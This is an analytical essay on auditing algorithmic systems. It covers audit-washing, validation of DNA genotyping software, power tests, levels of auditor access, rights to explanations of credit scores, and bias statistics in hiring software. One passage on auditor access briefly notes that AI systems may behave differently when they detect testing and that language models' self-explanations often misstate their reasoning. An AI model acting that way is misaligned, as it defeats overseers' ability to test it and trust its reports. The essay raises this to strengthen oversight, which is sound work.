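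These auditors can mostly examine only government bodies. A public body can use its contracts to require suppliers to let auditors examine their software, and the Court has recommended clear agreements with suppliers since 2021. Such a clause would have helped with the passport photographs, but it would not help an applicant whom a private employer rejects using a vendor's software. A state auditor can examine the public body that enforces the rules on such tools, as the New York State Comptroller did with the city's hiring-audit law, but it has no right to the vendor's files.

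## The critic's view: audits can lend credit to bad systems

Some critics would object to auditing even if state auditors could open every vendor's files. They think an audit often leaves a doubtful system in place and gives its owner a report to cite when people complain. Accountants, outside researchers, standard-setters and public auditors, by contrast, all assume that such a system needs a better examination.

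The critics' argument is older than the current interest in algorithms. Michael Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, attributes the rise of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. Organisations responded by formalising their work so that auditors could check it, which did not necessarily improve the work. Power argues that audits also impose their own values, often with harmful effects that nobody intended.

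Suppose the benefits office's auditors want to see a written reason in every flagged file. Officers who used to phone claimants about a discrepancy might spend that time writing the reason instead. At the next audit, the auditors would find a reason in every file, even if more claimants had lost money over misunderstandings that a phone call would have cleared up.

In a later essay, *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power discusses criticisms that the book concentrated on Britain, lacked a theory of how the effects of auditing persist, and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means picking cases where the effect has already appeared. The last criticism also applies to critics of algorithm audits, because a collection of bad audits shows that audits can go wrong but not how often they do.

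### Audit washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, in their paper for the German Marshall Fund, use "audit-washing" for an audit that gives false assurance because it is inadequate or lacks clear standards. As with greenwashing, the organisation gets the credit without doing the work. Goodman and Tréhu support auditing, but they want every audit law to settle four things:

- who conducts the audit, with what qualifications, independence and access to data;
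- what the auditor examines, which might be the model alone or also the people who use it;
- why, meaning the legal or ethical objective that the auditor checks;
- how, meaning the methods and standards.

The hiring-software company HireVue advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the auditing firm found no bias, but that HireVue had not let it examine the most controversial features, such as facial analysis and predictions of employee performance. Anyone who wanted to read the audit first had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. An employer who heard only that HireVue had "passed" would not have known that the audit left those features out.

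Even a tough auditor can lend credit to a bad system if a bad result has no consequences. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors reported that some of its decisions were "significant setbacks for civil rights". But nobody had defined what would count as failing the audit or set a penalty for it. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more, but not all, of the auditors' proposals.

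Goodman and Tréhu also warn that a standard can leave organisations with little reason to do better than the auditor requires. Staff who expect an audit may even avoid looking for problems, or keep quiet about those they find.

### Five DNA audits that met the standard

An audit can have published criteria and still fail to serve its purpose. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which American forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence, including samples that mix DNA from several people. An analyst enters the crime-scene sample, the suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the evidence. With three contributors, a ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect and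 two strangers left the DNA as if three strangers did.

A laboratory must test the software before using it in real cases. ASB 018, a standard published in 2020 by the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, sets requirements for these tests. The tests are supposed to show which samples the software can't analyze reliably, so that the laboratory does not use it on them.

Jin and colleagues found five public reports, all on the program STRmix. Two came from New York City's laboratory and the others from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County in Florida. The researchers listed every "shall" requirement for laboratories in ASB 018 and chose the most permissive reading where the wording was ambiguous. For example, they accepted any statement that the test samples suited the intended use. On that reading, all five reports could comply. The researchers then compared the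 reports with the aims they had identified in the standard and its factsheet.

| Aim | Wording of the requirement | What the reports contained |
|---|---|---|
| Test the software together with the analyst | Evaluate "user input parameters" | Two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors |
| Judge results against limits set in advance | "Address" accuracy and related measures | Vague descriptions such as "high" and "as expected" |
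| Test enough samples | Perform "sufficient" studies | 17 five-person mixtures in one report, 40 in another |
| Restrict use where the software fails | No duty to state any restrictions | No restrictions by type of sample |

A laboratory that enters the true number of contributors when it tests the software removes a source of error that analysts will face in real cases. This could matter a great deal in court. In one New York report, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software sometimes missed a real contributor as a result.

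The word "sufficient" also hides large differences. Suppose each five-person mixture simply passes or fails, and all of them pass. The calculation used earlier for the benefits office's 60 files gives the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence:

17 mixtures: 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 16%

40 mixtures: 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7%

Both laboratories could claim to have done enough, because the standard sets no minimum and does not make them justify their choice.

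Maryland's laboratory reported that the software wrongly linked people to a sample in up to 1.3% of tests and missed real contributors in up to 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not defined acceptable performance beforehand. Judges may still give weight to compliance. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court treated a genotyping program's compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit its results.

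The study has limits. Its five reports are a small and possibly unusual sample, since STRmix's developers say that 91 American laboratories use the program. Three of the reports were older than the standard, and only the Maryland laboratory claimed in its report to comply with it. A strict assessor might have failed some of them. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. The laboratories were also testing their own use of the program, which is not an independent audit in the accountant's sense, although an independent auditor who applied the same vague criteria could pass the same work. The study is good evidence of what ASB 018 permits, but it does not show that any particular DNA result was wrong.

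### The objective that auditors take as given

Better wording would fix much of this, but it would not answer the critics' deeper objection, which Geiger and colleagues explain with a coin. An auditor can toss a coin many times to see whether it favours heads, and can watch for cheating by the person who tosses it, but neither check can show whether people should be using a coin to decide the matter.

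The benefits office uses a model to find people who may have received too much money. It could instead have built one to find people who received too little. Unless the existing model is among the few that state auditors examine, it could pass every audit without anyone asking why the office chose to look for overpayments.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, call this risk "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict and turns it into a technical target. When auditors measure how well the system meets that target, the original choice seems to have their approval. This can happen without anyone intending it. The paper's main example is an American health algorithm that predicted patients' costs well, when hospitals needed to know how ill the patients were.

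The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made a broader case against audit-centred policy in 2023. It argued that audits and impact assessments impose procedures that companies can treat as a routine expense, whereas a clear prohibition would force them to change what they do. The institute also doubted that more public participation would help, because the work would often fall to researchers and to the communities that the systems harm, who have the least money and time for it.

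### A power test

Ragnedda and Ruiu want to keep technical audits and add four questions, which they call a power test. The first is who defined the problem. At the benefits office, the auditor would record who decided to look for overpayments, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without the model. The second is who controls the data, the model and the equipment, and whether the office could change suppliers without losing access to its records.

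The third is who benefits and who bears the errors. If officers spend half an hour on each of the 1,000 flagged claims, that takes 500 hours. If each of the 600 people with correct claims spends five hours finding documents, that takes 3,000 hours. The office's accounts include its own 500 hours but not the claimants' 3,000.

The last question is who can contest a decision. The auditor would check that claimants can see and challenge the data, reach an official with the power to change the result, and get a remedy in time. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want the people affected to have a say in the system's goal before the system goes into use.

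They do not propose a new regulator, because existing rules already contain parts of the test. For example, NIST's framework includes a decision on whether to use AI at all, and the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. But the Act only encourages these deployers to involve affected groups "where appropriate".

Ragnedda and Ruiu accept the objection that nobody elected the auditor to make policy. They would have the auditor identify the choice and the people responsible for it, and leave legislators, regulators and courts to judge it. That division is sensible, but it sets no standard for passing the test. The office could name the official who chose the goal, list two alternatives it had rejected and carry on as before. The genotyping reports show how little an organisation may do when a rule only requires it to "consider" something. The question about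 contesting decisions is the most promising of the four, because an auditor can check how many people appealed, how long they waited and how many got their money back.

### When critics would withdraw the system

For some systems, critics fear a good audit result more than a bad one. Geiger and colleagues describe how opponents of police surveillance used the findings of *Gender Shades* but worried about companies correcting the errors, because they argued that police deploy face recognition mostly in minority neighbourhoods and better software would mean closer surveillance of the people already watched most. Gebru and others later audited the products that *Gender Shades* had tested and found no significant gaps, but they warned that passing such a test was a "low bar".

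Another reason to withdraw a system is that the idea behind it may be false. Goodman and Tréhu cite scholars who complain that audits of hiring software can seem to validate pseudo-scientific theories. If a candidate's face doesn't show how well they will work, software that scores faces is useless even if it gives men and women equal scores.

An adequate audit may sometimes be impossible. Geiger and colleagues report that the company behind ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire in cities, resisted a full audit, and that an outside test would have been dangerous and impractical. A city could reasonably decide not to buy the system for that reason.

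Withdrawal has costs too. Suppose the benefits office switched off its model and investigated 1,000 claims at random.

| | With the model | At random |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims found | 400 | about 60 |
| Native-born people with correct claims investigated | 360 (5%) | about 760 (10%) |
| Foreign-born people with correct claims investigated | 240 (13%) | about 180 (10%) |

Random selection would treat the two groups alike, but the office would find far fewer incorrect claims and investigate more people who had done nothing wrong. If the office halved the number of investigations, it would find only about 30 incorrect claims.

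### What the defenders reply

Defenders of auditing can point out that nobody could draw up such a table without first examining the system. An audit that finds problems also gives other people evidence to use. *Outsider Oversight* credits outside audits with contributing to voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings and the recall or redesign of algorithms. The Dutch students got their money back after an audit showed whom the risk profile had singled out.

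An audit can also lead a company to withdraw a system. After users noticed that Twitter's image-cropping software tended to cut out Black people's faces, the company released the code and held a contest for outsiders to find more biases. It stopped using the software for most image previews, as Verma and colleagues recount.

Even forensic validation has protected some defendants. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, in which courts excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. The courts could exclude the results only because the laboratories had established limits, so the rulings support making validation standards stricter rather than abandoning validation.

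Not all of these successes support the kind of audit that lawmakers prefer. *Outsider Oversight* itself observes that most policy proposals concentrate on internal audits that the company commissions, pays for and controls. The results of audits by hostile outsiders are little help in predicting how well internal audits will work.

Defenders of audits also reply that every alternative needs someone to establish the facts. A regulator cannot enforce a ban without finding out who still uses the banned system, a court needs evidence of harm, and a licensing authority has to test what it licenses. Officials examined a company's system in two of the AI Now Institute's preferred examples, the Australian competition regulator's case against the travel site Trivago and the investigations of the face-recognition company Clearview AI. The institute prefers these inspections because officials checked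 for a breach of a clear legal standard and could use other evidence, such as executives' testimony.

Critics are right that some facts are much easier to establish than others. An inspector can find out whether an employer analyses candidates' faces far more easily than whether the analysis is fair enough. This is a reason to write clearer rules, but someone would still have to check that they were followed. Power took a similar position in the 1990s, when he wrote in The Independent that rigorous audits were necessary and that Britain's mistake was to let a narrow kind of audit displace other forms of accountability.

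### Facts and values in the dispute

Researchers could settle some of this disagreement by comparing audited agencies with similar unaudited ones to see which corrected more errors. They could also test whether judges and buyers examine a system less closely once they hear that it complies with a standard. Neither study would rely only on examples of bad audits.

The claim that audits displace stronger laws would be harder to test. The AI Now Institute points to industry's enthusiasm for voluntary frameworks. In 2022, a US Chamber of Commerce vice-president praised such frameworks to Congress and called prescriptive regulation premature. Companies' preference for voluntary frameworks doesn't show what Congress would have passed without them.

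Other parts of the dispute are about values. Lowering the error rates of face recognition does not settle whether a city's police should have it. Geiger and colleagues therefore want auditors to treat a finding as material for public argument, not as a certificate that ends it. At the benefits office, random selection would spare about 60 foreign-born people an unnecessary investigation and subject about 400 more native-born people to one. An auditor can check those numbers, but people who accept them can still disagree about whether to switch to random selection.

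## How much of the system must an auditor see?

Nearly everyone in the debate over auditing asks for transparency, but often for different readers. Members of the public want to know which systems an organisation uses, and for what. A claimant whom the benefits model flagged wants to know why. An auditor wants enough evidence to judge whether a claim about the system is true. Verma and colleagues separate these needs, using "transparency" for the availability of information about a system, "explainability" for making its decisions understandable, and "auditability" for whether someone independent can check the system against a standard.

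An organisation can provide one of these without the others. If the benefits office published its model's code, few claimants would learn why the model had flagged them. Sending each claimant a clear letter instead would explain the flag but leave an auditor with almost nothing to test.

### What a public register can do

Registers of algorithms are meant for the public. Verma and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to appear in an EU database before they go on the market. An entry for the benefits model might name the software company, the purpose of the model and the kinds of data it uses. A journalist who found the entry would know whom to ask for more information, and an audit office would learn that the system exists, which it might not otherwise know.

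An organisation writes its own entry, and the entry would not show how often the model was wrong or what threshold was in force in March. The benefits office also has a good reason not to publish everything, because dishonest claimants who knew the exact weights could fill in the form to keep their scores below 70.

An auditor can test whether a register is complete. For example, the auditor could take 40 software contracts from the office's purchasing records, find out which cover scoring or ranking people, and look for those systems in the register.

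### What the affected person can demand

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company must tell someone about an automated credit decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. CK asked for an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit, and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

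An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought that CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data produced the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's answer.

The Court of Justice instead required the agency to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used and how. Just handing over a complex formula or describing every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

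If the agency believes an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see. The Court also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

CK therefore gets an account she can understand, while an authority or court can get the confidential material. Her case shows why an explanation alone is not enough. She could see that the one she already had contradicted the decision, but only someone with the agency's records could find out why.

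National courts are still working out the limits of this right. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, describes four judgments of 21 October 2026 about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA won its appeals, and a court in Dresden must hear the cases again. But the judges rejected its general plea of trade secrecy. If a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. The judges questioned whether the right covers the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), warns against dismissing the judgments as outdated just because SCHUFA is already replacing the model.

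In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court decided that the macroeconomic statistics a credit bureau uses in its formula are not personal data on their own, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. The GDPR's right of access to personal data therefore does not cover them, although an auditor would need them to recompute a score.

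A benefits claimant may have a weaker right than CK, because the right CK relied on applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, and an officer looks at every file the benefits model flags. If officers took four seconds to confirm each flag, a claimant could argue that the score had made the decision, but the office holds the logs the claimant would need to prove it.

### Why an explanation may miss the real reason

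Two common ways to explain a score are feature attribution, which divides the score among the facts that went into it, and counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the facts that would have led to a different result. Suppose the benefits model used only two facts and produced these scores:

| | Same address all year | Moved in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Declared income matches the tax record | 30 | 40 |
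| Declared income differs from the tax record | 50 | 75 |

A claimant who has moved and whose income figures differ from their tax record scores 75, above the threshold of 70. Whoever writes the letter to the claimant can choose between two true explanations. One is, "If your income had matched your tax record, you would have scored 40 and we would not have flagged you." The other is, "If you had not moved, you would have scored 50 and we would not have flagged you." The first suggests that the claimant made a mistake. The second might prompt a complaint, since people are allowed to move.

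With feature attribution, the office has to divide the 45 points between this claimant's score and the lowest score of 30. Correcting the income would remove 35 points and undoing the move would remove 25, but those add up to 60. A popular solution, called Shapley values, adds the facts one at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of each:

Income: (20 + 35) ÷ 2 = 27.5

Move: (10 + 25) ÷ 2 = 17.5

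These now add up to 45. But the model adds either 10 or 25 points for a move, depending on the income figures. It never adds 17.5, which is the average of the two.

Even a perfect description of the calculation would not explain why the model counts a move. Officers may once have investigated mostly foreign-born claimants, who also moved more often, so most of the false claims they found came from people who had moved. The model could then have learned to treat moving as a warning sign. The letter would mention the change of address but not the officers' earlier choices, which an auditor could discover only from the training data and its history.

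An auditor who cannot see inside the model has to infer which inputs affect the score by changing them and watching the result. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) warns that many methods of this kind do not reliably identify which inputs caused the output. A dishonest company can also exploit them to make harmful decisions look innocent. When a language model explains its own decision, the explanation often does not match how it reached that decision. A system may also behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested, so auditors sample live decisions as well.

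### From outputs to records

Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. At the benefits office, they would work like this:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit invented claims to a copy of the model and record the scores |
| Partial, or "grey-box" | Also see some internal values, such as the probability behind each score |
| White-box | Inspect and experiment with all the model's parameters and internal calculations |
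| "Outside-the-box" | Read documents, training data, logs and earlier test results, and question staff |

People sometimes draw these lines differently. Casper and colleagues put source code in the last row, while others count it as part of white-box access. An auditor can also have the last kind of access without the others, as when a state auditor reads an agency's files but never runs its model.

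In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. One of their objections is that a system can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. If the benefits form had 20 fields with ten possible answers each, there would be 10^20 possible claims, and an auditor who tested a million a second would need about three million years. Auditors therefore have to choose which inputs to test, and may miss faults they did not think to look for.

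Random testing is not much help with rare faults. If a fault affects one claim in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random test claims will include an affected one is:

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.10

Someone reading the code might notice the fault in minutes.

As in tests that use matched job applications, a strange result from a black-box test does not show which part of the system caused it. A developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the system's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

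With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would affect the output most, instead of guessing. The auditor can also examine what information the model's internal state contains. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor who collects even-handed answers has only shown that the chatbot behaved well in those conversations. If the auditor cannot tell from the model's internal state whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot will not pander.

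Most of the evidence in the paper concerns image classifiers and large language models. A model that scores benefits claims may have only a few dozen weights. White-box access would then be easy to use, but would probably add less than records about the model. Even with access to every weight, an auditor who queried the system in December would find a threshold of 70 and no sign that a supervisor had lowered it for 11 days in March.

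*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. The same training data can produce many models, depending on the settings and the training method. Querying the finished model lets an auditor observe behavior that they cannot reliably predict from the data or training code alone. Black-box tests also reveal fewer of the company's secrets, and auditors can often repeat them after the company rebuilds the model.

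Cen and Alur accept that such tests do not show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Around 2017, for example, a formula behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional posts. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have led the company to examine and justify that choice.

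Both papers accept that auditors sometimes need more than black-box access, but they differ mainly over how often. Casper and colleagues want white-box access and supporting records whenever an audit calls for close scrutiny. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because auditors cannot examine many systems if they have to tailor their methods to each one.

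### Matching the access to the claim

Diakopoulos argues that the level of access should match the scope of the audit. The benefits office might make six claims that each need different evidence:

| The office's claim | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Changing only the place of birth does not change a claim's score | Scores for matched pairs of claims |
| The model had enough examples of self-employed people to learn from | The training data and a record of how officers chose past investigations |
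| The threshold was 70 all year | A log of every change to the threshold |
| Wrongful flags are equally common among native-born and foreign-born claimants | Investigation results, a sample of unflagged claims and each claimant's place of birth |
| An officer read every flagged file before any payment stopped | Case logs and interviews with officers |
| The office had good reasons for choosing 70 | Minutes, test results and interviews with managers |

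An auditor can check the first claim from outputs alone, as long as the version tested is the version in use. Even if the claim is true, the model could still disadvantage foreign-born people through other facts about them, as the Dutch student-grant profile did with students from migrant families.

The auditor can check the claim about wrongful flags without querying the model, because the results are in the case files. Cen and Alur's minimum therefore makes sense for claims about how a model would behave, but an auditor of past decisions can sometimes do without it.

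Cen and Alur propose using a hypothesis test to decide how much further access an auditor needs. The auditor starts with a presumption, decides in advance how much risk of a wrong finding is acceptable, and works out what evidence would overturn the presumption. If the system's outputs cannot provide that evidence, the auditor can justify asking for more access.

The presumption also affects how willing an organisation is to cooperate. If the auditor presumes that the threshold was 70 all year, an office can keep its clean result by withholding the log. If the office must prove this instead, it has a reason to show the auditor the log. The legal presumption in the Dutch Facebook case put similar pressure on Meta.

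### When several suppliers hold the evidence

The benefits office may not have all the evidence. Suppose the software company releases an update that adds 5 points to every score. The company's tests show no problem because the ranking of claims is unchanged, and the office's log shows none because the threshold is still 70. But every claim that used to score between 66 and 70 now gets a flag. Separate auditors could give the company and the office clean reports without either auditor discovering that hundreds more people were under suspicion.

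For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for research on audits that could catch such problems. They found 58 that dealt with how the parts of an AI system work together, or how the system works with its surroundings. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Only 10.3% assessed compatibility, meaning whether the connections between the parts work properly. Some papers claimed to audit a whole system but measured only the model.

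Only about a quarter of the papers discussed involving outside vendors, and nearly three quarters took an internal approach. Davis and colleagues think limited access may explain why insiders play such a large role, since they already have the data and technical permissions. In an audit of AstraZeneca's AI development, the company's dependence on outside partners for training data and models limited what it and its auditors could examine.

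The review is better evidence about research than about practice. The team searched mostly academic databases, in November 2024, so it could easily have missed audits that companies paid for and never published. Its percentages do not measure how often real auditors fail to get a supplier's records.

An auditor would need access to more than the benefits office. An audit clause in the office's contract with the software company could open the company's records, but the company might need similar clauses with its own suppliers. Davis and colleagues point to medical devices, where a shared audit programme gives authorities full access to the systems under audit, even though the companies also have intellectual property to protect.

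### Secrecy, privacy and security

Companies have some good reasons for limiting access. The more an auditor sees, the easier it is to rebuild the product, and Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably its most valuable intellectual property. The benefits model's training data include private details of people whom officers once suspected of fraud. Leaked weights would help anyone who wanted to deceive the model. The law sometimes supports these objections. For example, the California Consumer Privacy Act's section on risk assessments does not require businesses to divulge trade secrets.

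Casper and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the risks. A company could let auditors run white-box tests through an online interface that prevents them from copying the parameters. It could give them a mock model and mock data to develop their tests on, then run the finished tests on the real model and data. Or it could have auditors work in a secure room on its premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules could set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. They also observe that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

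These proposals address much of the concern about secrecy. A company can reasonably refuse to publish its training procedure, but it has a weaker case for withholding it from an auditor who must keep it confidential. The technical details are less settled. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor could reconstruct the model from certain combinations of internal values, and they suggest a procedure for resolving disputes over particular requests.

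A secure room would probably suit the benefits office best. The auditor could read the code and compare case files with places of birth without taking either away. But the office would control the computers and might be able to see what the auditor was looking for. Other researchers could not repeat the work as they can repeat a test of a public website. The auditor would need the right to choose the tests, keep a record of the results and report any refusals. Casper and colleagues want all auditors to disclose their access and methods, because readers cannot interpret a clean result without knowing what the auditor could examine.

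### What would settle how much is enough

Casper and colleagues mostly compare what different techniques can do, rather than complete audits. Researchers could compare complete audits by planting known faults in copies of a scoring system, its data and its logs. They would randomly assign audit teams to different levels of access, give every team the same number of hours and count the faults each team found. They would also need to count false alarms, because a team with thousands of documents might report many harmless oddities.

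Suppose teams with black-box access found 40% of the faults and teams that also had the records found 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level, the researchers would need this many attempts to find a fault at each level of access:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 94

They would need more if each team looked for several faults, because a skilled team would tend to find most of them and a weak team would tend to miss most of them. They would also have to break down the results by type of fault. A team with only black-box access cannot find an altered log, so the researchers could make black-box testing look as bad as they liked by planting enough altered logs.

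Comparing published audits would be a cheaper way to test whether wider access helps, provided that the auditors reported what access they had. But companies with few faults to hide may be the most willing to open their records. Audits with wide access could then find fewer faults than audits with narrow access, even if the extra access helped auditors find them.

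## What can a bias test establish?

An auditor who has all the records still has to decide which numbers to compare. Bias audits usually begin with selection rates, which take minutes to calculate. The result can change depending on how the auditor groups the decisions, which stage of the process they examine and how they define an error.

### The ratio and the significance test

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate, *s*₁, divided by that of the most selected group, *s*₂:

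*r* = *s*₁ ÷ *s*₂

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, the American term for a hiring practice that puts a group at a substantial disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

The ratio ignores how many people applied. If 6 of 10 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants pass a screening test, the ratio is 0.67, but one more Black applicant passing would raise it to 0.83. Auditors therefore also check whether chance could explain the gap, usually with a two-sample test of proportions:

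*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and *p* is the share of all applicants who passed. If both groups had the same chance of passing, *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. The 20 applicants give a *z* of −0.9, so the gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same pass rates, *z* would be −8.9, so chance would be a very poor explanation.

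The two checks can disagree. The benefits office's ratio of 0.86 satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the difference is statistically significant, with *z* about −17. The ratio also makes the disparity look small because it compares the shares of claimants who were not flagged. The model flags 20% of foreign-born claimants, about 2.7 times the 7.5% rate for native-born claimants.

In the United States, the 0.8 threshold is losing official backing. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US government, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination because employers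 could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, wants to rescind its part of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the commission had not issued one when the National Law Review described the plan.

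Employers who stopped testing would still be taking a risk because, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out, liability for disparate impact does not disappear with the guidelines. An auditor can still calculate the ratio, but now needs a justification other than the federal guidelines for calling 0.79 a failure and 0.81 a pass.

### Gaps that cancel out

Suppose an employer uses the same software to screen applicants for two jobs.

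| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67, against Black applicants |
| Job B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67, against white applicants |
| Both jobs | 160 of 300 (53%) | 160 of 300 (53%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and each gap is statistically significant (|*z*| ≈ 3.3). An auditor who pooled the two jobs would report no gap, but a Black applicant for job A gains nothing from the advantage that other Black applicants have in job B.

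Pooling can also create a gap. For example, the pass rate for every group might be 60% for job C and 20% for job D. If two-thirds of white applicants but a third of Black applicants choose job C, and the rest choose job D, the pooled pass rates are 47% for white applicants and 33% for Black applicants. The ratio is 0.71, although the groups' pass rates are equal within each job.

Ferrara describes how a single model can similarly favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that its overall selection rate looks fair. Ferrara's test divides each score among the features behind it, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If the second model predicts better than chance, the first is reaching its scores differently for different groups. An auditor would want to know this even if the selection rates were equal, but would still have to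 find out whether the difference had a legitimate explanation.

### Four million applications to one vendor

The hiring-software company pymetrics, whose paid academic audit caused the argument over the term "third-party", later gave its records to a different group of researchers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not veto their findings.

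Applicants to these employers played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers treated a score above 0.5 as a recommendation.

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold, and pymetrics had published a similar result. But the federal guidelines were written for judging one job at a time, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

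Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which demands stronger evidence when there are many tests and aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the findings. It makes a considerable difference to the results for Black applicants:

| | Result | Corrected for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 136 of 772 (17.6%) | No |
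| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | Yes |
| Black applicants' applications that went to such positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | Yes |
| Black applicants who applied to at least one such position | 36,921 (30.7%) | Yes |

The lower count is the better estimate of how widespread the problem is. A regulator deciding where to investigate might still reasonably start from the longer list, because it can look at each case more closely before accusing anyone.

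The affected positions were a tenth of the total but received a quarter of the applications. This may have made their gaps easier to detect, because a significance test is more likely to detect a given gap among 2,000 applicants than among 40. Some of the other 690 positions may have had gaps that the test could not detect.

Bommasani and colleagues estimate that the models would have recommended another 11,513 of these applications if they had recommended Black applicants as often as the most selected group. Pooling positions by broad occupation, a fairly fine-grained grouping, still hid this disparity. The only average ratios below 0.8 were for Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering.

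The earlier paid audit examined seven pymetrics models and found that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Both findings can be true, because a model may treat groups equally among the people its developers test it on but unequally among those who later apply for a particular job. Auditing the training process is therefore a poor substitute for checking the outcomes.

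About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues think they underestimated the total adverse impact because they could not count those applicants or test positions where too few applicants stated their race. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race score differently from those who do not.

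The study also has no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to begin an investigation, but it does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. The researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

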